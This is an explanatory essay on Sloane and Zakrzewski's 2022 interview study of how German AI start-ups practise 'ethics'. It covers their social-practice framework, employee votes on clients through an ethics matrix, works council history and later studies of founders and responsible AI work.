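# Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski's study of AI ethics in German start-ups

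## What the study asked and how it was done

*German AI Start-Ups and “AI Ethics”* is an interview study of what people in German AI start-ups mean by "ethics" and what they do in its name. The sociologists Mona Sloane and Janina Zakrzewski published it in the proceedings of the 2022 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a yearly academic meeting on the social effects of computing systems. "AI ethics" usually refers to efforts to keep AI from harming people, for instance by treating some groups worse than others. Much of that work consists of lists of values published by companies, governments and expert groups, and of technical tools for putting those values into effect. Sloane and Zakrzewski instead asked what small companies already do when they think they are being ethical, and where those habits come from.

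Sloane led the project at the Tübingen AI Center in southern Germany. She is now an assistant professor of data science and media studies at the University of Virginia, whose School of Data Science describes the German research as a completed three-year project with federal funding. Zakrzewski is a research associate in a group that studies the reorganisation of knowledge practices, according to her Weizenbaum-Institut staff page.

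### The gap in 2022, and since

Sloane and Zakrzewski complained that research on what AI practitioners do all day was growing more slowly than other work on AI ethics. Technical researchers were producing fairer ways to cluster and rank data, and philosophers were proposing virtues for technologists. Others were designing socio-technical innovations, which are tools or procedures that change how people work with AI as well as the technology. Examples include audits and model cards (short standard reports on what a model is for and how well it performs). Some researchers had studied practitioners. Jacob Metcalf and Emanuel Moss, for example, had described the "ethics owners" of Silicon Valley, employees who manage a company's ethical footprint. But little of this research dealt with start-ups, which face the same regulation as large firms with less money and expertise to meet it. Sloane and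 Zakrzewski worried that researchers who do not know a company's routines will design tools that the company ignores or adopts only for show.

That gap has narrowed a good deal for industry as a whole. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed studies that had questioned or observed people in industry about responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. They found 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, including two from 2019, 21 from 2022 and 49 from 2024.

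Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to secure support for this kind of work, and they leave open how a small firm could sustain clear responsibility for it. They also found that generative AI was badly under-studied. Sloane and Zakrzewski's interviews don't fill this gap because they took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Deng and colleagues count the 2022 study among their 161. They cite it mainly for the influence of culture, particularly the finding that Germany's works councils helped to institutionalise ethical frameworks. (Employees elect a works council, or *Betriebsrat*, which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent.) They state this finding a little more firmly than the original evidence supports. Sloane and Zakrzewski make the connection by reading their interviews alongside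 historical literature, and none of the interviewees they quote mentions a works council.

### Social practice theory

To study routines, Sloane and Zakrzewski used social practice theory, a sociological approach that explains stability and change through the activities people share. It focuses on social practices, which are routine activities such as driving or designing AI, more than on the individuals who carry them out. The study uses the version from Elizabeth Shove, Mika Pantzar and Matt Watson, who hold that every practice combines three elements. *Materials* are objects, tools, infrastructure and the human body. *Competences* are skills and shared know-how. *Meanings* are the social and emotional significance that taking part has for people.

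Driving has all three elements: the car, the road and the driver's body; the ability to steer and to guess what the lorry ahead will do; and what driving stands for, perhaps independence or adulthood. A practice becomes stable when its elements link up, but it can still change, because people keep making and remaking the links, and a change in one element alters the others.

Shove, Pantzar and Watson are interested in how much survives such changes. The design of the car continued that of the horse carriage, and they relate driving on the left in Britain to the fact that people usually held a sword in the right hand. In their view, new practices mostly grow out of old ones. Sloane and Zakrzewski apply this idea to AI companies, arguing that a tool or rule that extends what people already do should "stick" better than one that breaks with it. The theory makes this plausible, but the interviews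 did not test it, since nobody in the study introduced a tool and tracked what happened to it.

### The anatomy of AI ethics

Shove, Pantzar and Watson also describe how practices join into bundles and larger complexes. Sloane and Zakrzewski wanted a narrower framework, suited to one profession and to life inside a company, so they extended the theory into an "anatomy of AI ethics" with five elements.

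Sloane and Zakrzewski define four of their five elements by reference to the fifth, the *principle*, a word they use in an unusual way. They mean a framework that steers collective behaviour inside a company, such as co-determination, the German tradition of employees taking part in company decisions. A principle need not be a value on a published list. It is both an ideal and a set of activities. For example, a firm might aspire to a culture of responsibility and also set up a working group to bring one about.

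*Needs* are the business problems that a company solves through what it calls ethics. Sloane and Zakrzewski write that ethics in these start-ups "materialized not altruistically" but because it was useful. Their main example is hiring. Founders found that scarce technical staff preferred employers who would listen to their ethical concerns, such as which clients to accept, so listening became a way to recruit.

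*Narratives* are the stories people use to justify how they put a principle into effect. Some take an if-then form, such as the story that if each person speaks up about their own concerns, then the company as a whole will be more ethical.

*Ethics materials* are the concrete objects, roles, tools and procedures in which all this takes form. Sloane and Zakrzewski list chat channels, advisory boards, codes of conduct, data security protocols and training, and one firm had a spreadsheet in which employees scored prospective clients. The category is deliberately looser than Moss and Metcalf's "ethics methods", which are repeatable routines that make conduct predictable and accountable. It also includes things like philanthropy and environmental campaigns.

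The last is *cultural genealogy*, the history of earlier practices from which a principle descends. For co-determination, that history runs back through the works council to the medieval guilds. Employees of German AI start-ups are not unionised, but Sloane and Zakrzewski think the old expectation of having a say has survived among them and is now called ethics. They say explicitly that they are not arguing for path dependency, the idea that German history forced this outcome.

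Three of these five elements come from splitting "meaning", one of the older three. Sloane and Zakrzewski first looked for meaning in the interviews and concluded that it divided into needs (what a company gets out of its ethics), narratives (how its people explain it) and cultural genealogy (what past the explanation draws on). Ethics materials plainly correspond to materials. Competences have no obvious successor, and Sloane and Zakrzewski say only that the new elements "broadly map" onto the old. That is unfortunate, because an anatomy with no clear place for skill could miss how much know-how matters. In more than 120 of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people whose job was responsible AI often lacked the expertise or training to do it well.

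Sloane and Zakrzewski call the five elements the "skeleton" of AI ethics, and the way people in a given setting enact them together the "soft tissue". The paper separates the two less cleanly than the metaphor suggests, since the part on soft tissue consists largely of the needs, narratives, materials and genealogy that belong to each principle. The distinction is still a useful reminder that one learns little from an advisory board or a code of conduct without knowing which need it serves and what story people tell about it.

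By the time of publication, the analysis had yielded ten principles: *Mitbestimmung* (co-determination), *Verantwortung* (responsibility), *Ehrlichkeit* (honesty), *Aufklärung* (education or enlightenment), *Austausch* (exchange), *Fortbildung* (training), *Absicherung* (coverage, in the sense of safeguarding), *Ordnung* (order), *Forschung* (research) and *Miteinander* (togetherness). Sloane and Zakrzewski keep the German words because they think translation loses some of the meaning, much as "cosy" doesn't fully convey the Danish *hygge*.

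Sloane and Zakrzewski describe in detail only two of the ten principles, co-determination and responsibility, which they call the most prominent. They name the other eight in a footnote. The count of ten is also somewhat imprecise, since they warn that principles overlap, and order and research both reappear in their discussion of responsibility. They don't report how many interviews supported each principle.

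### Interviews and coding

Sloane and Zakrzewski asked what range of meanings "ethics" has among German AI start-ups, which social assumptions and cultural processes underlie those meanings, and which principles, processes and practices give ethics concrete form. They wanted to see how AI practitioners themselves describe ethics and act on it, so they chose semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer covers a set list of topics but can pursue whatever else comes up.

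By December 2021 the team had completed 64 interviews, 60 in German and four in English. Founders and co-founders made up 64% of the interviewees, employees 30%, and representatives of start-up associations or accelerators (programmes that coach young companies) the remaining 6%. The team found them through the KI Bundesverband (the German association of AI businesses), the University of Tübingen, the web pages of industry events and their own contacts. Any company that called itself a start-up and offered AI technology qualified.

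Each interview covered seven topics, which the team drew from a review of the literature on AI ethics and from the focus of the study:

- the start-up's background and the AI it built or used
- how the interviewee defined ethics, and what part ethics so defined played in the company
- ethics in the design of the technology, including whether anyone measured it
- the social role of AI in general, and its relation to inequality
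- the German start-up scene, including public funding as against venture capital
- professional responsibility and accountability
- regulation, data protection above all, and its relation to ethics

At first the interviewers asked an abstract question about how ethics took concrete form in the company. Later, when they knew the field better and could ask more targeted questions, they replaced it with a thought experiment called the "post-it question". Interviewees pictured their organisation as a set of connected spheres, each made up of people and processes linked by a shared task, level of hierarchy or product. They then imagined having an unlimited stack of sticky notes bearing the word "ethics" and putting one wherever ethics played a role.

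The exercise moves people from general opinions to particular meetings, roles and documents, and lets them define ethics themselves. It also favours reports of ethics activity. Someone given as many notes as they want will probably place a few, and an interviewee whose company does nothing about ethics has to resist the exercise to say so. Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge that ethics materials stood out in their data partly because they had asked about them.

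Sloane and Zakrzewski analysed the interviews using grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from their material in repeated rounds instead of testing an existing one. They transcribed the recordings, removed identifying details and coded the text, which means labelling passages so they can be compared across interviews. The first labels came from the seven topics and from social practice theory. As patterns appeared, the researchers revised the labels and asked more pointed questions in later interviews. This process produced the anatomy, but the starting theory also shaped it, because the coders were looking for materials and meanings from the first round. The anatomy is best taken as one informed way of ordering the interviews, and a team using another theory might have ordered them differently.

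### How much the evidence can bear

Taking part was voluntary, and Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards companies in the networks they could reach, companies already thinking about ethics, and companies that regard helping researchers as the ethical thing to do. A start-up that never thinks about ethics had little reason to answer the invitation. The study can therefore show that certain practices exist and how they work, but not how common they are.

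The sample had roughly two founders for every employee, which matters because one of the two detailed cases is about employees having a say. A founder who reports that staff feel heard is giving management's account. Sloane and Zakrzewski suggest that their own position contributed to the imbalance. Both describe themselves as white, middle-class, native Germans with degrees from elite institutions. They think this may have helped them reach founders, many of whom are like them in these respects, and limited their access to employees.

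The best check on such accounts would have been participant observation, in which researchers spend time inside an organisation and watch what people do. The team had planned to do this at start-ups and accelerators in places such as Tübingen and Berlin, but the Covid-19 pandemic reduced the fieldwork to scheduled video calls. It also made it much harder to find people to interview. Observation might have yielded less than the team hoped anyway, since nearly all the interviewees said that their whole company was working remotely, and some start-ups had no office.

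Scholars of social practice have long disagreed about whether interviews can reveal practices. Some doubt it, because an interviewee only reports what people do and the researcher never sees it. Others reject the idea that observation is the gold standard, arguing that interviews bring in the stories people tell about their practices, which an observer might never hear, and that an interview is itself a social practice. Sloane and Zakrzewski side with the second group and argue for a range of methods.

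Their reply is persuasive for part of the anatomy. Interviews are a good way to collect narratives, because narratives are things people say, and founders are well placed to explain which business needs they had in mind. The reply is much weaker for what happens day to day. Interviewees may be wrong about whether employees really raise the concerns everybody expects them to, or about how often an objection changes a decision, and they may flatter the firm. Sloane and Zakrzewski half concede this in the same passage, where they call observation and informal conversation on site "essential" for recording social practices.

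The narratives in the paper are Sloane and Zakrzewski's summaries, although they appear in quotation marks as if someone had spoken them. According to a footnote, they combine statements and stories from several sources. The paper also contains real quotations, two of them with the German original in a footnote. These quotations deserve more weight as evidence of what a particular person thought.

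Industry research in general has the same weakness. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher observes and questions people as they work. The reviewers call for more long-term and ethnographic research, which Covid-19 prevented Sloane and Zakrzewski from doing.

Later studies of founders in Germany give some idea of the views that self-selection may have left out. For *How do Startups use AI?*, Sammet, Gillig and Foo (2024) had 30 founders and co-founders sort 43 statements about AI from most disagree (−5) to most agree (+5). They then used statistical analysis to group founders with similar views. The largest group, of 15, agreed most with the statement that AI takes over operational tasks and makes them efficient. That group placed the statement that using AI brings "profound ethical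 challenges" at −3, and the smallest group, of five, placed it at −5. The remaining ten founders also tended to disagree with it.

Sloane and Zakrzewski conclude that start-ups largely ignore ethics. This goes somewhat beyond what the study showed, because a founder can care about ethics and still deny that translation software or a text generator raises profound problems. Several founders explained that a person checked every result. The sample is also narrow, since every participant was recruited through the start-up centre of one Munich university. And the question was how young companies *use* AI, whereas Sloane and Zakrzewski were mainly interested in companies that offer it.

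*Investigating European Founder Perceptions of the Impact of AI on Startups* (von Hayek, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, is a closer match in that respect, though less substantial. Von Hayek interviewed 17 people, all but one of them founders, at ventures with AI at the core of their product. Eleven of the ventures were based in Germany. Two interviews were pilots and were left out of the final analysis. The founders ranked five factors by their importance for success, and most put "Compliance and Ethics" last, behind data, business model, talent and investors. A founder might rank compliance very differently from ethics, but the study combined them. Many interviewees were annoyed with European regulation, and some of the low rankings may reflect that annoyance more than any view of ethics.

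Neither study is strong enough to overturn the 2022 findings, and neither really conflicts with them. Sloane and Zakrzewski hold that ethics in a start-up serves business needs. If they are right, a founder may without contradiction rank ethics last among the causes of success and still give employees a vote on clients, because good engineers are hard to keep.

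## Ethics as co-determination: employees vote on clients

The study's most concrete example comes from one of its first interviews, with the founder of a start-up that used computer vision (software that interprets images) to optimise production in mechanical manufacturing. Employees had asked for a say in which industries and clients the company worked with, and above all wanted to be able to refuse military clients. Sloane and Zakrzewski use the outcome of this request to explain *Mitbestimmung*, or co-determination, as a principle of AI ethics.

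### The ethics matrix

The company's leadership set up an "ethics council" of three people: an employee, a doctoral candidate who was not on the payroll, and a student. The council surveyed the staff on what they considered ethically relevant. The answers, grouped into clusters, became the "ethics matrix", a spreadsheet in which employees scored each prospective client or project. A high score meant a serious ethical problem.

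The company then averaged the scores and compared the result with preset thresholds. A project below the threshold was "okay". One just above it was "in the middle", and staff took it to the ethics council for an individual decision. Senior management rejected "extreme cases" outright.

Sloane and Zakrzewski don't give the scale, the thresholds or any real scores, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten employees score a project from 1 (no concern) to 10 (grave concern), and any average below 3 passes. If nine give it a 1 and one gives it a 10, the average is (9 × 1 + 10) / 10 = 1.9, and the project passes without discussion even though one employee has grave concerns. A second 10 would raise the average only to 2.8. It takes three 10s, for an average of 3.7, to bring in the council. But if all ten employees are slightly uneasy and give the project a 4, the council has to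 discuss it.

An average score reflects how many people share a concern better than how strongly anyone holds it. That may be a reasonable way to choose customers, but a lone objector could be the only person who knows something about the client. A company could guard against this by sending every project with even one very high score to the council, though the paper doesn't report whether this company did.

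Military work can also be hard to recognise. The start-up introduced the matrix partly to examine complicated cases, particularly supply chains that lead indirectly to military applications. Such cases are common in its line of business. According to DIHK (2026), the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, 21% of industrial firms in southern Germany are part of the defence industry's supply chain, compared with 9% in the east. Nationwide, 31% of large industrial firms make military or dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) or supply firms that do. A start-up selling factory software would struggle to avoid all of these firms, so it would have to decide how indirect a client's link to weapons must be for the work to be acceptable.

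### What the founders wanted from it

Sloane and Zakrzewski identify three needs behind co-determination. Companies had to keep re-establishing shared values, make the reasons for decisions visible to everyone, and attract and keep staff they could not pay very much.

The founder was candid about the last of these. The company depended on young people "willing to work for lower salaries", so it had to offer surroundings they liked, which meant free beer after work, cereal and "real participation". In the blunter German original, printed in a footnote, the founder recalls wondering how to compensate people for the low pay and adds "*Also ganz betriebswirtschaftlich*", roughly "so, purely as a business matter". The English version omits these words and marks the cut only with dots.

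It also leaves out the end of the passage, where the founder says that the participation was real because it concerned the clients, and that nobody finds morally questionable deals acceptable. The full quotation makes the founder sound both more calculating and more convinced that the objections were right. It supports Sloane and Zakrzewski's view that ethics in these companies met a business need, but it is weak evidence that ethics was nothing more than that.

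The narratives closely match the needs. One narrative is that employees must have a voice in important decisions, such as which clients to take on, so that together they can define a "moral compass" for the company. Another is that young technical staff demand involvement in ethical decisions, so a start-up must offer it to hire the ones it can afford. A third is that openness about such decisions keeps up morale.

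Some leaders without a spreadsheet "took the temperature" at all-staff meetings, asking how people felt about the company's direction and new projects. Others held a regular *Stammtisch*, traditionally a gathering of the same group at the same tavern table, to discuss company matters, including social and environmental concerns. These arrangements are much looser than a vote. A manager can leave such a meeting with whatever impression is convenient, because it doesn't produce a number, like the average of 6.2, that people can ask about later.

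### What employees gained

Employees at the computer-vision company gained a regular occasion to object before a contract was signed, and some insight into why the company accepted or refused work. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found that people who raise ethical issues at technology companies take on great personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised backgrounds. When everyone fills in the same spreadsheet, objecting is routine and need not mark anyone out as a troublemaker. Sloane and Zakrzewski don't say whether colleagues and managers could see who had given which score, which would affect how well the process protected employees.

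Employees voted on clients, but the founders "still effectively made each decision", as Sloane and Zakrzewski note in a parenthesis. They describe the aims as active participation, transparency and making employees *feel* that their opinion mattered and was respected. The paper reports no case in which the vote overruled the founders, or in which the founders gave up a contract they badly wanted. It describes only one of the three council members as an employee, and nothing in the account suggests that the staff elected any of them. The vote was partly meant to make up for low pay, but it left pay unchanged.

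If founders let employees vote on clients to attract scarce staff, they may stop when hiring gets easier. In the German start-up association's annual survey, Startup Verband's *DSM 2026* (2026), 15% of start-ups called the shortage of skilled workers a large or very large obstacle, down from 30% two years earlier. No one has shown that companies dropped such votes as hiring became easier, but employees who have a vote only because staff are scarce would have little leverage to keep it.

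### From the works council law to the start-up

Sloane and Zakrzewski trace co-determination through the conflicts of the industrial revolution, when large numbers of people first worked for a single employer. They mention the Silesian weavers of 1844 and the big strikes by textile workers and miners around 1900, which in their account eventually led the young Weimar Republic to put workers' representation into law.

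The law had begun to change earlier. According to the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, which studies labour law, Germany's trade code provided for voluntary workers' committees from 1891. They became compulsory in Bavarian mining in 1900 and in Prussian mining in 1905. A 1916 law for wartime production, part of the history behind the vote on refusing military clients, extended the requirement to firms important to the war effort. In November 1918 unions and employers' associations agreed that every firm with at least 50 workers should have a committee.

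Germany's first national works council law, the *Betriebsrätegesetz* (1920), required a council in every firm that normally employed at least 20 people. The councils had to represent employees' common economic interests to the employer and also help the employer achieve the aims of the business. This double purpose supports Sloane and Zakrzewski's case. A founder who gives employees a voice because it is good for the company has not necessarily departed from the tradition of co-determination.

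The National Socialists destroyed these institutions. Sloane and Zakrzewski date the law's end to 1933, when they say the regime began dismantling the unions. The labour lawyer Klumpp (2020), in *100 Jahre Betriebsrätegesetz*, dates the law's formal repeal to 1934 and explains that National Socialist thinking did not allow for independent employee representation.

After the war, works councils and strong unions became part of West Germany's reconstruction. In 1950 and 1951, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer negotiated a compromise that kept parity co-determination, in which labour and owners have equal representation, for coal and steel but did not extend it to other industries. According to *Works Constitution Act* (1952) in German History in Documents and Images, politicians and both sides of industry wanted a law for companies more generally that gave workers "a measure of participation". The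 result was the Works Constitution Act of 1952.

Sloane and Zakrzewski present the 1952 act as the law now in force. They leave out its 1972 successor, which considerably strengthened the councils and governs them today, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Works Constitution in Germany* (2025). The slip doesn't damage their argument about continuity, but the later act is a better starting point for a reader who wants to know what employees can demand. The last law they cover, the Codetermination Act of 1976, puts employee representatives on the supervisory boards of corporations with 2,000 or more employees, a size few start-ups will ever reach.

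### Legal rights and voluntary votes

According to IAB-Forum, the magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, current law says employees should elect a works council wherever there are normally at least five permanent employees with voting rights. Most start-ups of that size could therefore have one, but almost none do. Researchers from the institutes IZA and ZEW added a question about works councils to a representative survey of German firms up to seven years old. IZA's *Betriebsräte spielen in Start-ups praktisch keine Rolle* (works councils play practically no role in start-ups) gives the results for 2023. Of 3,900 young firms with employees, 0.15% had a works council. Among the 1,460 with at least five employees, the share was 0.41%, or six firms, and those six were probably not technology companies. In 2021, 8% of German workplaces of all ages had a works council, covering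 38% of employees.

Sloane and Zakrzewski know that the councils are in decline. They cite research suggesting that employees of small companies can negotiate directly with management and see less need for a council, and that councils are rarer in companies run by their owners.

Works councils and the start-up's ethics council differ in their powers as well as in how common they are. IAB-Forum lists the works council's duties as hearing grievances, checking that the employer obeys labour law and collective agreements, and bargaining over personnel and social matters such as hiring, dismissals and working hours. The list does not include the choice of clients, so the employees of the computer-vision company had a say on a question that a works council would not normally bargain over. But an employer cannot dissolve a works council, while the founders could presumably have deleted the spreadsheet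 at any time.

AI has somewhat strengthened works councils' statutory rights. Employers must give the council the information it needs about the introduction and use of AI tools throughout the project, according to the law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). Covington also lists a duty under the EU's AI Act to inform the council before the employer puts a high-risk AI system into use at work. Since a 2021 reform, the Works Constitution Act has treated an outside expert as necessary whenever an employer introduces or applies AI, so councils no longer have to argue that they need one, according to the law firm Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*.

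Regional labour courts in Schleswig-Holstein and Cologne ruled in 2024 and 2025 that delivery areas without local management cannot elect their own works councils, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *No works council election for app/AI organisations*. In the Cologne case, instructions sent through an app did not count as management. The new rights are also limited to AI that an employer uses in its own workplace, so they would help staff question a system that ranks job applicants but not help engineers who object to selling image recognition to an arms manufacturer.

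### How German is it?

Few start-ups have works councils, so the tradition of co-determination would have to reach them as the inherited expectation that Sloane and Zakrzewski describe. They also point to the *Mittelstand*, Germany's small and medium-sized, often family-owned companies, where owners keep control but cultivate trust and a give-and-take with their staff. This seems the closer precedent, because a founder who consults everyone and then decides is acting more like a considerate family employer than like one whose works council can take it to court.

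Testing either explanation would require a comparison with another country, and the study covers only Germany. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google then said it would not renew the contract. These workers had no works council law or German tradition of co-determination behind them, yet they wanted much the same thing as the staff of the computer-vision start-up. Sloane and Zakrzewski contrast German start-ups with the growing movement of technology workers in the United States.

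Project Maven narrows the cultural explanation without refuting it. German history is not needed to explain why engineers object to military work, or why employers listen to people who are hard to replace, but it might still explain the form of the response. Google's employees had to organise a public protest against a contract their company already had, while the German founders responded to a request by setting up a standing procedure for future requests. Company size could also explain this difference, because Google was a giant and the start-up was small enough for everyone to fill in one spreadsheet. A start-up of that size in Boston or Manchester might have done the same.

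Sloane and Zakrzewski acknowledge that the strong presence of principles in their findings could be read as specific to German culture, but say they "can neither confirm nor deny such an interpretation". This caution is in tension with their earlier statement that the principles had clearly identifiable roots in German history and culture. A practice can have German roots without being peculiar to Germany, but a study of one country cannot establish how far those roots explain the practice.

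A German-British project called ROSALIE, which began in 2025, may help by comparing how people in the two countries perceive, attribute and act on responsibility for AI. The German Research Foundation (DFG) project description, *RespOnSible ArtificiaL Intelligence Ecosystems*, lists 30 expert interviews, half in each country, and detailed case studies of five British and five German organisations. For each case study, the researchers plan to analyse documents and interview three to five experts.

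Britain has no comparable tradition of works councils, so finding similar votes on clients there would count against a specifically German explanation. The documents could also show what founders leave out of their accounts, such as how often a company turned down work after staff objected. But the project has not yet reported results, it focuses more on responsibility than on co-determination, and the organisations need not be start-ups. Five cases per country would also make it hard to separate the effect of labour law from differences in funding, industry or company size.

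### Military work since the invasion of Ukraine

The computer-vision company was not alone in refusing military work. Almost every interviewee who talked about ethics described such refusal as ethical. This is one of the broadest findings in the paper, although it appears only in a footnote, and the self-selected sample probably exaggerated its breadth. It is also the finding most likely to be out of date, because the interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

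Investors have since moved money into defence. Start-ups in defence and dual-use technology received 17% of German venture capital in 2025 but made up only about 2% of deals, according to the digital industry association Bitkom's *DefTech Report 2026* (2026). The best known is Helsing, a Munich drone manufacturer founded in 2021. By September 2026 it had more than 1,000 employees and was valued at €16 billion, Poelchau (2026) reported in *Frisches Kapital für junge Waffenschmieden*. In October 2025, 30% of investors surveyed by the state development bank KfW had already put money into security and defence companies, and nearly half intended to do so within a year, according to KfW Research's *Investors have their sights on the security and defence industry* (2025). The federal government's start-up strategy of July 2026 was the first to focus on defence companies, according to n-tv's *Bundesregierung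 will erstmals Rüstungs-Startups fördern* (2026).

Attitudes are harder to measure. Bitkom asked founders in defence and dual-use technology whether they felt their work was valued in Germany. In January 2026, 65% said yes, up from 41% a year earlier. Only 37 founders took part in 2026 and 44 in 2025, and all had already chosen the field. The public has also become more supportive of defence. In a survey of 1,095 people, most supported stronger national defences, including higher spending, according to Leipzig University's *Majority of Germans support increased defence capability* (2026).

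The stigma of military work has probably weakened since 2021, including among staff at ordinary AI start-ups. But these surveys covered investors, defence founders and the general public, so they don't show how much it has weakened among the people Sloane and Zakrzewski interviewed. An engineer at a civilian company who has to score a military client may want a stronger army and still not want to build its targeting software.

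If employees who once gave a drone manufacturer an 8 now gave it a 2, a client that used to fail the ethics matrix would pass it, with no change to the thresholds. This kind of co-determination doesn't fix which clients employees will refuse, so those who first asked for a way to turn down military clients could one day be outvoted by their colleagues.

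## Ethics as responsibility, and the place of written principles

*Verantwortung*, or responsibility, came up in almost all of Sloane and Zakrzewski's conversations. They describe an individual form, which belongs to each employee, and a collective form, which belongs to groups of employees and to the company as a whole. Responsibility can be based on something as simple as an expectation that people will speak up when something seems wrong, whereas a company that lets employees vote on clients needs a procedure for doing so.

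### Speaking up, alone and together

Individual responsibility is mostly informal. A data scientist at one start-up trusted the rest of the team to flag ethical concerns if they "sensed" any. Another interviewee described regular feedback meetings where the company expected employees to raise problems, including ethical ones. According to Sloane and Zakrzewski, no written rule requires employees to report concerns about a product, but the expectation is so strong that people regard it as a system of "checks and balances" for the whole company.

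Collective responsibility usually took the form of working groups, which employees tended to start themselves. They discussed the company's internal processes, sustainability and jobs lost to automation. Some groups met at lunch or after work. In one example, employees cooked together in the company kitchen while they talked about product ideas and specific dangers, such as injuries from automatic doors that use sensors to detect people. They then shared their points with everyone else through an internal newsletter.

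Other start-ups let employees do this on company time. One interviewee belonged to a voluntary group whose task was to write a comprehensive ethics strategy for a growing company. Some members did research, others drafted the text, and the group presented its findings at regular meetings with senior management. Paying people for these hours is better evidence of commitment than letting them use the kitchen. But Sloane and Zakrzewski don't report whether the company adopted the strategy or whether anyone made the doors safer.

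### What companies wanted from responsibility

Co-determination helped start-ups hire, while a shared sense of responsibility, including for the environment, was assumed to strengthen bonds between colleagues and across levels of the hierarchy. Companies wanted order, meaning unwritten rules and a habit of complying with the law, above all German and European data protection law. They also used responsibility as marketing. Clients understood AI poorly, so a start-up had to convince them that it was reliable.

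The start-ups justified all this with several narratives. One is that everybody has a duty to raise concerns, which gives the company a kind of "ethics insurance". Another is that responsible AI means basing products on research and being open about how they work. A third is that companies need to signal responsibility to investors, clients, employees and regulators. Others concern formal order, either through clear frameworks for everyone's tasks and commitments or through full compliance with regulation.

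These narratives can conflict. If ethics means complying with the law, an engineer troubled by a legal product has no ethical grounds to object, but if it means speaking up, the same engineer has a duty to do so. Sloane and Zakrzewski list the narratives without asking which should take priority in such a case, and their interviews probably couldn't settle the question.

The ethics materials are just as varied, including internal and external advisory boards, chat channels, compliance officers, research projects with universities and the use of open-source models. Some companies supported local charities or let employees join the Fridays for Future climate strikes during working hours. Much of this has little to do with AI, so a start-up could have many ethics materials and never examine its product for harm.

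### Owners, citizens and workplace rules

Sloane and Zakrzewski trace the company's side of responsibility to an ideal of the German business owner. Prominent owners often saw doing good as a religious duty that included treating workers well and, increasingly, protecting the environment. Owners of smaller firms also gave to local causes. After the Second World War, this ideal became part of the social market economy, the German model that uses social policy and regulation to restrain capitalism and maintain a welfare state.

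The employee's side comes from ideas about citizenship. A good citizen keeps informed, votes and is willing to take public office, but a democracy can't force anyone to do all of this, so it counts as a virtue. The lunchtime groups fit this description because members gave their time freely and nobody could order them to care. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, also observes that organisations had practices of responsibility long before they had AI. This supports the general idea of continuity, but not the specific German origins.

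A third part of the history concerns the *Betriebsordnung*, a company's rules on conduct that isn't directly part of the job. Such rules may cover whether employees can listen to the radio, drink alcohol, accept gifts or use company equipment privately, and they typically set penalties. The National Socialists gave employers complete power over these rules. Today, Sloane and Zakrzewski write, an employer must involve the works council, a requirement they attribute to the Codetermination Act.

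The Codetermination Act is the wrong law here, since it concerns supervisory boards. The council's right to a say over workplace rules comes from section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, whose list of matters for co-determination begins with workplace order and employee conduct. Sloane and Zakrzewski name the right act in their footnote on works councils and mention workplace rules among the council's tasks, so this looks like a slip.

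A more important limit is that the right belongs to the works council, and hardly any start-up has one. Without a council, founders can set such rules themselves, within the limits of employment law and their contracts. Sloane and Zakrzewski accept that many start-ups have no *Betriebsordnung* but argue that its legacy survives in the expectation that employees will speak up. This argument is probably the weakest part of their history of responsibility. Employees can be punished for breaking a rule against drinking at work, whereas raising a concern is voluntary. Checking a product for danger also seems closer to the job itself, which the *Betriebsordnung* does not cover.

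### When ethics depends on volunteers

The interviewee from the strategy group said that its members came from the populations most affected by potential harms from AI, such as women and queer people. The interviewee said that "questions appear" for these people because they are not in the majority. Their experience may well help them notice problems that colleagues would miss. But relying on them also means that those with the most to lose from a bad product do the extra work of preventing it. Sloane and Zakrzewski report this about one group at one company, and they don't discuss whether it is fair.

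The company has no obligation to act. No particular person has to answer a worry raised in a newsletter, and there is no deadline for a response. If employees say nothing, managers may assume the product is fine, even though employees may have been too busy or nervous to object. Informal responsibility is cheap and quick, which suits a small firm, but it makes the company's ethics depend on who happens to work there.

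Interviews by Ali and colleagues show what can happen to people in this position. Most of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked on responsible AI at large companies, the smallest with about 6,000 employees. Colleagues were usually friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but product launch deadlines took priority. Companies judged staff by measures such as revenue and user numbers, which rarely captured the value of preventing harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics workers relied on. One interviewee left an employer after realising that if a serious problem came up close to a launch, they would in effect become a whistleblower, with no protection. A woman of colour said that people with marginalised identities were the most invested in the work, much as in the German strategy group.

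Some of these interviewees also used the phrase "checks and balances", but for much firmer controls. At a few of the companies, every new product had to go through an impact assessment, and a committee had to review and approve sensitive ones. The German start-ups used the phrase for employees who were merely expected to speak up. A start-up may not need a committee if its founder sits at the next desk. But an employee there can hardly object anonymously, and the founder who might be annoyed by the objection also decides that employee's future.

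Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, and responsible AI work has since become more professional. Deng and colleagues found that early studies often described individual advocates who improvised, while studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, oversight boards and routine tests for fairness. Some employers even make good documentation one of their practitioners' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies, spread over the whole period, reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. A specialist job doesn't make it safe to object either, since most of the people who described the risks to Ali and colleagues had held one.

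### Pressure from investors and clients

Founders are under pressure too. Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 young American start-ups in fields such as healthcare, business analytics and fitness. Many valued scientific rigour, but the investors and clients they depended on either couldn't judge it or cared more about business. The entrepreneurs therefore advertised their products as "AI", though many privately thought the term had no precise meaning and one called it "just a buzz word". They tried to keep their standards high inside the company.

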